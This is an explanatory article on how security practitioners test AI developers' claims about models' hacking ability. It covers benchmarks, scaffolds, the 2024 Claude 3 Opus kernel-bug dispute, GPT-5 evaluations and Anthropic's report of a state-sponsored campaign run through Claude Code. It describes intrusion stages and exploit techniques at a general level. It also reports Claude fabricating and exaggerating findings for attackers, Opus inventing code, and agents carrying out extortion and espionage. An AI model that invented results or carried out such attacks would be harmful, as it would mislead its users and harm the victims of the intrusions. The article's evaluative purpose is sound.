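# Security practitioners' skepticism toward AI developers' claims about hacking ability

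## How security professionals and AI developers test claims about hacking ability

The AI developers that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, regularly publish accounts of how well those models can hack. Since 2024, security practitioners, who defend or test networks, research flaws, track attackers or maintain exposed software, have disputed many of these accounts. Some disputes are about whether a test resembled a real attack or how worried a hospital or bank should be. Many are about whether the announcement was an advertisement.

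Security professionals and AI developers also have different ideas of evidence. Sociologists call a community's shared habits for deciding what counts as knowledge its epistemic culture, and the security trade had formed its own long before anyone tested language models for hacking ability.

### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion is a series of separate tasks, and skill at one does not guarantee skill at the next. It usually starts with reconnaissance, when the attacker works out which machines, services and people the target exposes. The attacker then looks for a vulnerability, a software flaw that could let someone do something they shouldn't be able to do. A vulnerability is called a zero-day if nobody who could fix it knows about it. To use the flaw, the attacker needs an exploit, which is a working input or program that takes advantage of it. The attacker gains entry to one machine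 with an exploit, or with a stolen password, which requires no software flaw. From there the attacker moves through the network, collecting passwords and higher privileges, and finally takes data or does damage.

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are easy to confuse. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI progress, illustrates the difference with an example. Someone who reads a program closely may spot a line that lets an attacker corrupt the computer's memory. To exploit it, they must work out the precise input that corrupts memory so that the program crashes or runs the attacker's code.

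*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the later stages with an attack that begins on a public website. An automated crawler finds a hidden address that accepts commands. The attacker sends one, confirms that the server runs it, and installs a web shell, a small page for sending more commands. The attacker then gains administrator rights on that server, gets past its antivirus software, moves to the application server and the database server, and takes control of the whole cluster.

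Security practitioners use standard frameworks to describe cyberattacks, and *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, builds on two of them. Lockheed Martin's Cyberattack Chain has seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of real attackers' behaviour, lists tactics (goals, such as initial access) and techniques (ways of reaching them, such as a malicious email attachment). A description of how a particular attacker works is called tactics, techniques and procedures, or TTPs.

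### What each kind of test covers

Most AI tests cover only part of the attack chain. The most common is the capture-the-flag exercise (CTF), in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string. A more ambitious test is the cyber range, a simulated network on which a model can attempt an attack of many steps. The range that comes up most often is "The Last Ones", from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. The goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a route that includes reconnaissance, exploitation, credential theft and movement between machines. By contrast, *CyberPersistBench* (2026) starts after the break-in and measures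 only whether a model can install itself and stay.

| Kind of test | What the model starts with | Stages it exercises | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF | A prepared system with a hidden string | Finding and exploiting a flaw, in isolation | Cybench: 40 tasks from four contests |
| Reproducing a known flaw | A description of an old vulnerability | Triggering the flaw | CyberGym: 1,507 past vulnerabilities |
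| Exploit writing | A description of a known flaw | Turning the flaw into control of the program | ExploitGym: 898 real vulnerabilities |
| Cyber range | Access to a simulated company network | Reconnaissance through to data theft | The Last Ones: 32 steps |
| Post-entry test | Limited access to a compromised machine | Installation and persistence | *CyberPersistBench* |

Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and concluded that evaluators concentrate on exploiting vulnerabilities while neglecting reconnaissance, evasion of defences and persistence. More surprisingly, Epoch AI found in June 2026 that no benchmark with room for higher scores measured how well models find vulnerabilities in source code, the skill that gets most of the press coverage.

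Scores also depend heavily on the test conditions. ExploitGym switches off standard security protections, while ExploitBench, a similar test, leaves them on. When Liu and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 against real web applications, it solved 16.1% of the tasks, and 33.0% when given more concrete hints. These hints can go as far as naming the vulnerable addresses and the type of flaw at each. A strong model can also score badly because of a poor scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a division of tasks.

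Test results can also depend on how attempts are counted. Many benchmarks use pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves in a single attempt. OpenAI reports results on its own cyber ranges as pass@16, which counts a task as passed if at least one of sixteen attempts succeeds. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 10% chance of passing under pass@1 and about an 81% chance under pass@16. Pass@16 fairly describes the odds for an attacker who can keep trying because failures go unnoticed, while pass@1 is closer to the truth when a failed attempt sets off an alarm.

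### What practitioners accept as proof

The basic proof of a claimed vulnerability is a bug that someone else can reproduce by following the finder's steps. A fix that the software's maintainers accept is stronger evidence, since they know the code and have little reason to flatter the finder. Many confirmed flaws then receive a CVE, an entry in the public numbered list of known vulnerabilities. Some AI tests have adopted similar standards. In CyberGym, a crash counts only if the same input does not crash the repaired version of the program, which helps show that the model triggered the flaw in question rather than a different one.

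Practitioners also want to see the failures, including false positives, which are reported vulnerabilities that turn out not to be real. Skilled people have to spend time dismissing each one. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that nobody outside the company could tell how often the model had flagged sound code. It is reasonable to ask for this information, because a list of successes doesn't show how much human sorting was needed to produce it.

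CVEs have limits as evidence, though. An entry establishes that a flaw existed, but not that a model found it unaided or that an older model would have missed it. A jump in the count may reflect a larger search budget as much as a more capable model, a problem Epoch AI ran into when it examined the CVE figures for spring 2026. Publication also lags behind discovery, so a shortage of new CVEs in the weeks after an announcement proves little. One commenter on Schneier's blog cited the absence of a flood of critical CVEs only ten days after Anthropic's announcement.

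For a claimed attack, practitioners expect a threat intelligence report, a published account of an attacker's operation that helps others detect it. They look for the attacker's tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) and for indicators of compromise (IOCs), which are traces such as a file hash, a domain or a network address. IOCs are useful because defenders at other companies can search for them right away. Full logs are stronger evidence still, and readers can use them to judge how much the human contributed. According to the security blog flyingpenguin, the research group OALABS published in June the complete session logs, including the misspelled prompts, of an amateur who had used commercial AI models to breach at least fourteen companies.

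### What developers publish

Developers describe a model's tests and safeguards mainly in a system card, which they publish when they release the model. The card typically includes benchmark scores, cyber range results, and a judgement on whether the model has crossed a risk threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has promised extra precautions.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the cyber risk thresholds that AI developers had in force at the start of the year. OpenAI had two, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and build working zero-day exploits in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise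 and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a stated goal. Magic, a smaller developer, had a more concrete threshold that included a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of finding zero-days.

Jackson and colleagues object that most of these definitions are vague. Words such as "meaningful" and "significant" have no stated measure. Several frameworks rely on uplift, how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it, but don't specify the baseline. It is often unclear whether the imagined attacker is a novice or an expert. An early version of OpenAI's framework included a number, a doubling of an operator's productivity on key tasks, but OpenAI later dropped it, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why. OpenAI's thresholds also concern hardened targets, but most public tests run on systems that nobody is defending.

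Developers also publish incident reports about people who misuse their models. The best known is Anthropic's November 2025 account of a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign in which the company estimated that AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. Developers can see the attacker's prompts, but victims can't and other outsiders mostly can't, so they have to take the developer's word. The telecoms company Verizon flagged this in its 2025 survey of data breaches, which TechInformed quotes as describing evidence of attackers using generative AI "as reported by the AI platforms themselves".

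### Four claims that people run together

Much of the quarrelling comes from treating four separate claims as one:

1. A model can do the task in a test.
2. A model can do it on a defended network.
3. Attackers are using models to do it.
4. Harm has risen as a result.

There is plenty of evidence that models succeed in tests, and few practitioners still dispute it. It is harder to show that they would succeed against a defended network. AISI states that its ranges lack active defenders and defensive tools, and that a model is not penalised for actions that would trigger alerts, so it cannot say whether a model that succeeds there could attack a well-defended system. Other researchers have begun to add defences. *CyberPersistBench* includes security controls, but they do not adapt to the attacker. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tests the same AI attacker on the same networks with and without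 AI defenders. Some of the ranges that Liu and colleagues built contain antivirus software and honeypots (decoy machines that catch intruders). The models sometimes altered their attacks to evade the defences, but they also set off honeypots and left warning signs.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers use AI. Their *International AI Safety Report*, a review by independent experts that governments commissioned, was much less certain about the resulting harm, because recorded attacks may be rising due to AI or because defenders have become better at noticing them. In one dataset they cite, the volume of data stolen by ten major ransomware families rose by 92.7%, but they judged AI's part in the wider growth of data and credential theft to be limited and probably secondary to other causes. The review dates from February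 2026, before that summer's incidents, but establishing cause is still difficult. AI's effect also has to be measured against what attackers could already do. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, said in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) that attackers had become very good without AI and that some ransomware attacks already took less than an hour.

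A later claim among the four can be true even if an earlier one is false. Criminals can profit from a mediocre model that writes convincing emails. Many organizations are badly defended, so a model that fails against a well-defended bank can still do real damage at a small clinic. A practitioner who shows that a test had no defenders weakens the claim about defended networks but not the other three.

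### The recurring complaints

The complaint about unrealistic tests is the most technical, and some of the people who build the tested systems share it. The builders of CAI, an AI agent that performed at the top of several CTF competitions, concede in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) that this does not guarantee the same effectiveness in the real world, where alerts are ambiguous and opponents adapt. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) treats benchmark scores as evidence of ability but warns against reading them as the probability of a real incident. Unrealistic tests can overstate or understate ability. Bengio and colleagues note that a model may score too high because the test questions were in its training data, or too low because the testers used a weak scaffold or the model got stuck at a point where a human accomplice would have stepped in.

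Some critics say AI developers overstate the threat from their models, while others say they understate it. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, told Insurance Journal that the official response to Mythos Preview went beyond what anyone knew about how its abilities would carry over to the field. An unnamed vulnerability researcher with early access to the model said that AI had been finding more bugs than anyone could handle "for months if not years", and that the hard part was checking and fixing them. That makes the announcement seem less novel, but it isn't reassuring. Jackson and colleagues worry that developers who watch for spectacular new attacks may understate the threat by missing gradual improvement in ordinary ones.

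In Schneier on Security's *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026), Schneier called the Mythos announcement "very much a PR play", but he also wrote that the model's abilities had really advanced and that the people panicking were right about the problem. These judgements are compatible because a company's motive for publishing a claim is a good reason to ask for more evidence but doesn't show whether the claim is true.

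Practitioners disagree widely. The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) brought together experts who, unlike Evans, expect attackers to hold the advantage in the near term. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's security chief, thought Mythos Preview helped experienced staff reduce false positives. SANS, a security training company, attributed part of the hype around the model to Anthropic's framing. In flyingpenguin's *How SANS Mythos Marketing Disappoints Defenders*, a practitioner accused SANS itself of marketing.

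Many of the people quoted also work for companies that sell security products, including Evans (Semgrep), Grieco (Cisco), Kaiser (now at Halcyon) and David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security and the sceptic Fortune (2026) chose to interview. Fear can help sell these products. In July 2026 Business Reporter (2026) ran paid content for the security vendor Illumio, warning that defenders had a "once-in-a-lifetime window" to prepare for Mythos and that it was closing.

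## Two early disputes: Claude 3 Opus in 2024 and GPT-5 in 2025

On 8 March 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, claimed that the company's new model, Claude 3 Opus, could read source code and find the kind of complex vulnerabilities that advanced persistent threats (APTs) use. APTs are skilled, patient attackers who often work for a state. Clinton wrote on X that he had only asked the model to play a cyberdefence assistant and look for a class of flaw. "Even with this trivial prompting", he said, it had found a vulnerability that Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, wrote up a month after Opus's training data ended. Using a vulnerability written up after that date was a sensible precaution, because the model couldn't have memorised the write-up.

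The flaw, CVE-2023-0266, was in the sound code of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Two routes through the code lead to a function that changes a sound setting. The kernel should take a lock before changing the setting, which makes other tasks wait. Only one route takes the lock, so two tasks can interfere with each other. A reader has to follow both routes across two files to notice that one lacks the lock.

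Sean Heelan, a security researcher with an Oxford doctorate in automatic exploit generation, read the chat that Clinton had shared and concluded that Opus had reported a different problem, which didn't appear to be a bug at all, and that its patch would not have fixed the real one. The technology news site The Stack covered the exchange. Clinton answered that the method needed some prompt engineering and results varied, but "the problem is found about half of the time". Heelan replied that Opus did not find it at all. On 11 March Clinton said he had written the post "for a broad, non-expert audience; sorry for the churn".

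If Heelan was right about the shared chat, Clinton's "half of the time" counted at least one false positive as a success. A hit rate is reliable only if the person scoring the results can recognize wrong answers, and this one looked like a competent bug report.

Heelan also published his check, *claude_opus_cve_2023_0266*, as code that anyone with access to the model could run. It contains three demonstrations. In the first, he gave Opus the relevant files, and it answered that the locks looked correct. In the second, he asked directly whether the kernel took the lock on the vulnerable code path. Opus answered yes and named a function that supposedly took it. When he asked to see that function, Opus printed it with two extra lines that took and released the lock. Those lines were not in the code he had supplied, and they would not have prevented the problem in that position. In the third,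 he told Opus exactly how to look for the bug, and Opus still missed it. When he reran Clinton's original prompt, he got a different false positive.

Heelan's demonstrations were enough to refute Clinton's claim about this bug, but a single bug is a small sample, and they don't measure how good Opus was at reading code in general. Alex Matrosov, who runs the firmware security company Binarly, told Clinton that the example showed only "negative value", because false reports tire out the people who check them. Matrosov also called Claude 3 the best model so far for code analysis.

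When Anthropic reported an AI-run espionage campaign in November 2025, The Stack brought up Clinton's post again as a reason for doubt.

### What changed Heelan's mind

Heelan kept testing newer models, and his results improved a great deal. In May 2025, in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025), he described an experiment with OpenAI's o3 on ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He started from a use-after-free vulnerability that he had already found by hand. In this type of flaw, a program releases a piece of memory and then keeps using it. He gave each model about 3,300 lines of code, told it to look for use-after-free flaws, and urged it to report nothing rather than a false positive. He ran the request 100 times per model, then tried o3 again on a larger body of code.

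| Model | Code supplied | Runs that found the known flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3,300 lines | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3,300 lines | 3 of 100 |
| o3 | 3,300 lines | 8 of 100 |
| o3 | 12,000 lines | 1 of 100 |

On the smaller input, o3 also found no bug 66 times and produced 28 false positives, so 8 of its 36 bug reports were right. The three counts add up to 102, which Heelan doesn't explain. He had also made the task easier by choosing the code with the answer in mind, including called functions to exactly the depth needed to understand the flaw.

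The larger input gave him the result in the post's title. Another report described a similar flaw that he hadn't known about. Two connections can share one user session, and if one logs off, the kernel frees the user's record while the other may still be reading it. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw as CVE-2025-37899 and links to the kernel's fixes. The 2024 dispute lacked this kind of proof, a real and previously unknown bug that the maintainers fixed.

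Heelan also learned from the report that his proposed fix for the older flaw had the same weakness. Some of o3's reports on that flaw had described the problem, while others contained the same mistake he had made.

Heelan wrote that language models had shown hints of promise since GPT-4 but had always fallen short of the hype on real problems until o3. He thought the chance of a correct answer was now high enough to be worth an expert's time. He still put the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to 50 in the larger run, expected some nonsense, and did not think o3 was about to replace expert researchers. He admitted that he hadn't tested whether his careful instructions helped, and compared them to saying a prayer.

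By January 2026, Heelan was testing a harder skill. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026), he asked agents built on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write exploits for a zero-day that one of his Opus 4.5 agents had found in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios with different protections and goals. GPT-5.2 solved every scenario and Opus 4.5 solved all but two. Most scenarios took less than an hour, and a full Opus run cost about $30.

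In the hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 had to write a file without QuickJS's own functions for doing so, which Heelan had removed. A sandbox stopped the exploit from starting another program, and a hardware protection blocked the usual way of stringing together pieces of existing code. The agent succeeded by chaining seven function calls through the routine that runs when a program exits. This took just over three hours and cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other agents Heelan ran in parallel.

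False positives were much less of a problem because a program could check the answer. To test whether an exploit had opened a command line, for instance, Heelan's software waited for a network connection that QuickJS could not normally make. Heelan thought such automatic checks made exploit writing ideal for what he called industrialisation, where the amount of computing attackers can buy limits their output, rather than the number of hackers they employ.

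Heelan cautioned that QuickJS is at least ten times simpler than the equivalent parts of Chrome and Firefox, and that the exploits used known gaps in the protections rather than breaking them in a new way. His larger doubt was about live networks, because an agent can fail repeatedly at an exploit on its own machine unnoticed, but one wrong move on a victim's network can get it thrown out. He thought his results revealed much less about moving between machines, keeping access and stealing data. He suggested watching for automation in a related job, site reliability engineering, where people keep live systems running and one bad command can delete a company's database. He knew of no company that had fully automated that job.

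heise online's *AI and Security* contrasted his study with "Trust me, bro" reports about Chinese attackers, because he had released his prompts and tools and discussed the limits of his results. He had stopped being sceptical of the models by then, but he was still sceptical of developers' tests. CTFs, artificial exercises and old vulnerabilities, he argued, reveal little about whether a model can find and exploit zero-days in hard targets. He wanted developers to spend billions of tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) attacking the Linux kernel and Firefox, and to publish the number of exploits even if it was zero.

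A few weeks later, Anthropic made a claim similar to Clinton's. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported the company's statement that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source code with "little to no prompting". Some readers dismissed it as an advertisement. Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher whose response Willison (2026) reposted, said that the researchers he talked to did not think it was a joke, and warned "do not bet against LLMs on this".

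But false positives were still a problem. ZeroPath, a company that sells code-scanning tools, tested Opus 4.6 on 435 C functions with known vulnerabilities, using four combinations of prompts and tools. At best, the model found about a quarter of the flaws, with many false positives and different results from run to run. ZeroPath has a commercial reason to stress that a model needs a product around it, but its result fits Heelan's 2025 figures. A model can find hundreds of real bugs in a large body of code and still miss most of the bugs there, while wasting a lot of reviewers' time on false positives.

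### GPT-5 in OpenAI's tests and in XBOW's agent

The opposite complaint came up in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) concluded that the model did not reach the company's "High" threshold for cyber risk. On more than 100 CTF challenges, the main reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, performed about as well as the older o3.

OpenAI also ran five scenarios on simulated networks, four of them "light" and one "medium". It tried each scenario 30 times, and gpt-5-thinking solved none of them unaided. Given a rough plan, it occasionally solved two of the light ones. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini did better. It solved one light scenario twice without help, and with hints it became the first model to solve the medium one, an attack on an online shop. OpenAI said this was probably because the smaller model tended to work for longer. That suggests the score partly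 depended on how long a model kept working, which testers can often change.

An outside firm, Pattern Labs, also tested gpt-5-thinking, with up to 50 turns per challenge and methods meant to bring out its full ability. The model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. In one challenge that o3 had failed, it read log files on a shared drive, forged a security certificate and rerouted another machine's traffic through itself to steal the hidden file. Pattern Labs still concluded that the model would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

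Eight days after the release, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) reported much stronger results in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*. Their company, XBOW, sells an AI agent that tests websites for security holes, and in 2026 it also tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview. De Moor and Ziegler argued that GPT-5 became far more capable inside XBOW's scaffold, but they did not dispute OpenAI's figures.

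On XBOW's internal benchmark, the agent's pass rate rose from 55% with a mix of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models to 79% with GPT-5. On live websites whose owners invite testing through HackerOne, a platform that pays for bug reports, the GPT-5 version broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time. It typically needed 17 steps to craft an exploit, down from 24. For one type of flaw, in which a website can be tricked into revealing private files, false positives fell from 18% to zero. However, XBOW found that its checking software had wrongly accepted some of GPT-5's results for another type of flaw.

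The title overstates what these comparisons show. XBOW compared GPT-5 with older models inside the same scaffold but did not publish a run of GPT-5 on the same targets without it, so the figures don't show how much the scaffold added. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, while XBOW compared it with Sonnet and Gemini and mentioned only in passing that it had gained little from o3. Both companies' results can therefore be correct. XBOW did show that GPT-5 had a large advantage over some strong models in a working product, which a reader of the system card would probably not have expected.

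### How a scaffold raises a score

Suppose a website lets visitors fetch a picture by name, and a specially crafted name makes it return a private file instead. In a basic test the model has a command line, some hacking tools and a limited number of turns. It might spend them all on the login page. XBOW's description of its agent suggests how a better scaffold would handle the same site:

1. A coordinating program lists the site's pages and sends an agent that specialises in file access to the picture page.
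2. The agent uses tools built for language models, which return the useful part of each response. It doesn't have to read whole web pages and lose track of what it has tried.
3. It tries a name, reads the error and adjusts the next attempt.
4. When it claims success, a separate checker tests whether the private file really came back. If it didn't, the claim never reaches the final report.
5. If the agent gets stuck, the coordinator can send another to approach the site from a different angle.

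*The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, an April 2026 security blog post by nebelwelt, contrasts agents that can run their own exploits with the practice of asking a chatbot to find bugs in a file. That practice sometimes worked very well but mostly produced worthless reports, because nothing tested the chatbot's guesses. If an agent's exploit fails, the agent can use that feedback to try to repair it.

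Small improvements also add up over a long task. Take an attack with five steps, each of which the model completes 70% of the time. If the steps are independent, it finishes the whole attack 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of the time. If the scaffold notices a failure and allows one more try at each step, the success rate per step rises to 91% and the rate for the whole attack to about 62%. The model is exactly the same in both cases. (This assumes that a failed step does no lasting damage, which is often untrue on a defended network.)

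A weak test setup therefore understates the threat, because attackers can build or download a better one months after the developer has finished testing. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its results were probably "lower bounds on model capability" and that better scaffolding could raise them substantially. But a lower bound below a danger threshold doesn't show that the model's real ability is also below it. OpenAI needed some reason to think that better scaffolding wouldn't push the model past the threshold. Pattern Labs' result on the hard challenges provided one, though there were only four of them.

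Extra effort to draw out a model's hacking ability doesn't always change its rating, either. In the same month, OpenAI published the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) for two models that anyone could download and modify. To estimate what a determined attacker might get out of them, OpenAI trained a version specifically on CTF challenges. It still scored three percentage points below o3 in one CTF test, and OpenAI judged that it remained below the "High" threshold. This was a serious attempt to raise the score, though it used training rather than scaffolding.

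### Did anyone confirm XBOW's result?

Nobody outside XBOW seems to have repeated its comparison, which would require access to its agent. pwnkit's *XBOW Analysis* lists other projects' scores on a set of 104 XBOW challenges, but the projects reported these scores themselves and worked under different rules. For example, only some read the source code. Each score is for a whole product, so GPT-5's contribution can't be isolated.

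XBOW also had a commercial interest in the result. If a model worked just as well by itself, customers would have less reason to pay for the company's platform. XBOW (2026) made the same sales argument about a newer model: "GPT-5.5 supplies the intelligence. XBOW operationalizes it".

*GPT-5 is not a good web application tester in 2025* describes an approximate check by a web tester who blogs as strayvoltage (2025). The tester couldn't get XBOW's agent, so ran GPT-5 in Strix, a publicly available scaffold. Over two and a half days, GPT-5 used nearly seven million tokens and found one vulnerability, after the tester had pointed it to the exact spot. On a page with a single line of flawed code, it never guessed the name of the input that would have exposed the flaw. Once it had the name, it used about a million tokens to confirm a bug that an ordinary scanner confirmed in under a second.

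strayvoltage suspected that companies like XBOW overstate their agents' independence and play down the work of their human staff. The post is candid about its own weaknesses: the tests were unscientific, the tester gave up on runs that seemed stuck, and success for AI could cost the tester a job. It can't settle whether GPT-5 was weak at the task or Strix was a poor scaffold. It does show how far apart two people's experiences of the same model could be in 2025, depending on what they ran it in.

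GPT-5 did well in another outside test that November. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes how the research group Palisade entered the model in live hacking contests. In one of the year's hardest events it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human competitors and just behind the team ranked third in the world. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 was "comparable to o3" at CTFs, since a model can match its predecessor and still beat most people. But that statement had given readers little idea of how good GPT-5 was.

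Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report* that third parties have "reportedly" used scaffolding to reveal more hacking ability in some models than developers measured before release. They cite two sources for this but don't name the models or testers or give any figures. XBOW's post could be one of the cases they mean, so their statement shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

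It is harder to say whether XBOW's result undermined OpenAI's rating. The "High" threshold covers automating either whole attacks on hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities. Pattern Labs had concluded that GPT-5 did neither, but XBOW's agent was finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in live websites. XBOW's post doesn't show how serious they were, so readers can't tell whether they would have counted as "operationally relevant". OpenAI had released GPT-5 without safeguards for "High" cyber capability. Seven months later, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) described GPT-5.4 Thinking as the company's first general-purpose model released with them.

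## Anthropic's report of an AI-run espionage campaign, November 2025

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organizations. The company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) called this the first documented cyberattack that ran at scale largely without human intervention. The evidence was in Anthropic's own logs and on the victims' networks, so nobody outside the company could do what Heelan did in 2024, when he reran Clinton's prompt using the same model and code.

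Three months earlier, in August, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) had described a similar case, in which a criminal used Claude Code to steal data and extort its owners. Anthropic called this practice "vibe hacking" and labelled the attacker GTG-2002, short for "Generative Threat Group", its internal term for people who abuse AI. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data Claude had extracted, rather than encrypting the victims' files as ransomware gangs usually do. Claude also analyzed stolen financial records to work out suitable ransoms and wrote the ransom notes. Most of the demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

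Anthropic presented the November case as an escalation because people were much less involved. It said the criminal in its August report had still been "very much in the loop", but in August it had credited Claude with making both tactical and strategic decisions. It also called both cases a "fundamental shift" and both attackers' use of AI "unprecedented", so readers of the August report had some reason to discount those terms in November.

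### Anthropic's account of the campaign

Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September. Over a ten-day investigation, it banned accounts, notified affected organizations and contacted the authorities. It named the group GTG-1002. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers, and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but gave no exact number and named no victims. Some coverage confused targets with victims. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opened by saying that Anthropic had claimed breaches at 30 or more organizations.

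The attackers first built a framework, a program that divided an attack into small technical jobs, gave each job to a Claude agent and kept track of the results. The agents ran ordinary security software, such as network scanners and password crackers, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to other programs. Nearly all the tools were open-source ones that professional testers also use. Anthropic divided the campaign into six phases:

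| Phase | What Claude did | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organization and started the framework |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped services and networks, often for several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| Exploitation | Looked for a flaw, then wrote and tested an exploit | Approved the attack |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and certificates and tested where they worked | Reviewed them and approved access to the most sensitive systems |
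| Data theft | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Documentation | Kept a running record of the attack | Apparently passed their access on to other teams |

Anthropic also reported that Claude frequently exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, a caveat that critics often quoted. Claude claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

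Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state with "high confidence" but did not explain why in its report. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, gave CyberScoop reasons the next day. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its choice of targets suited China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he couldn't disclose. Working hours are weak evidence because an attacker can fake them. The overlap in infrastructure could be strong evidence, but outsiders can't judge it without seeing it.

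### Did Claude do 80 to 90 percent of the work?

Anthropic stated its best-known figure in two ways. It wrote in the full report that AI carried out 80–90% of the "tactical" work, and in a shorter blog post with the same title that AI performed 80–90% of "the campaign". The second version seems to include strategy and preparation, which the first leaves out. When Republicans in the US House of Representatives took up the case two weeks later, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) more carefully called it an "AI-assisted, partially autonomous" operation.

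Anthropic said it had inferred the share from the operation's pace, number of requests and activity patterns, but it published no formula. It did publish two worked examples with times for Claude and the operators, which allow a rough check. If the operators spend *h* minutes on a job and Claude spends *c*, the human share of the time is *h* / (*h* + *c*). Pairing the shortest human time with the longest Claude time gives the lowest human share, and the reverse pairing gives the highest.

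| Example | Claude's time | Operators' time | Lowest human share | Highest human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 2 / 242 = 0.8% | 10 / 70 = 14.3% |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 5 / 365 = 1.4% | 20 / 140 = 14.3% |

By this measure, people did about 1 to 14% of the work and Claude did the rest. If long jobs also needed long reviews, the human share was 3 to 5%. That is lower than Anthropic's estimate that the operators did 10–20%, possibly because the examples leave out the first phase, in which people did nearly all the work.

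Counting steps gives a different answer. The first example lists 14 actions by Claude and 2 by the operators, a human share of 12.5%. The second lists 9 and 2, a human share of 18%. These figures fit Anthropic's estimate well, but only because the count gives "maps attack surface" the same weight as "approves exploitation".

Time is also a poor measure of who did the work, because a one-minute decision can take more skill than hours of scanning and determine everything that follows. The review times look short as well. Anthropic wrote that Claude's fabrications required "careful validation of all claimed results", which is hard to do in ten minutes after an agent has worked for four hours. Either the operators checked less carefully than Anthropic described or the examples leave out some of the checking.

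The human role looks much larger when decisions are counted. Anthropic estimated that each hacking campaign had perhaps four to six critical decision points. People made the decisions at all of them. According to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, the operators' interventions could be as brief as "yes, continue" or "don't continue". With these replies, the operators decided whether to move from looking at a target to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. Klein told CyberScoop that a person reviewed Claude's list of a target's systems before Claude started testing them.

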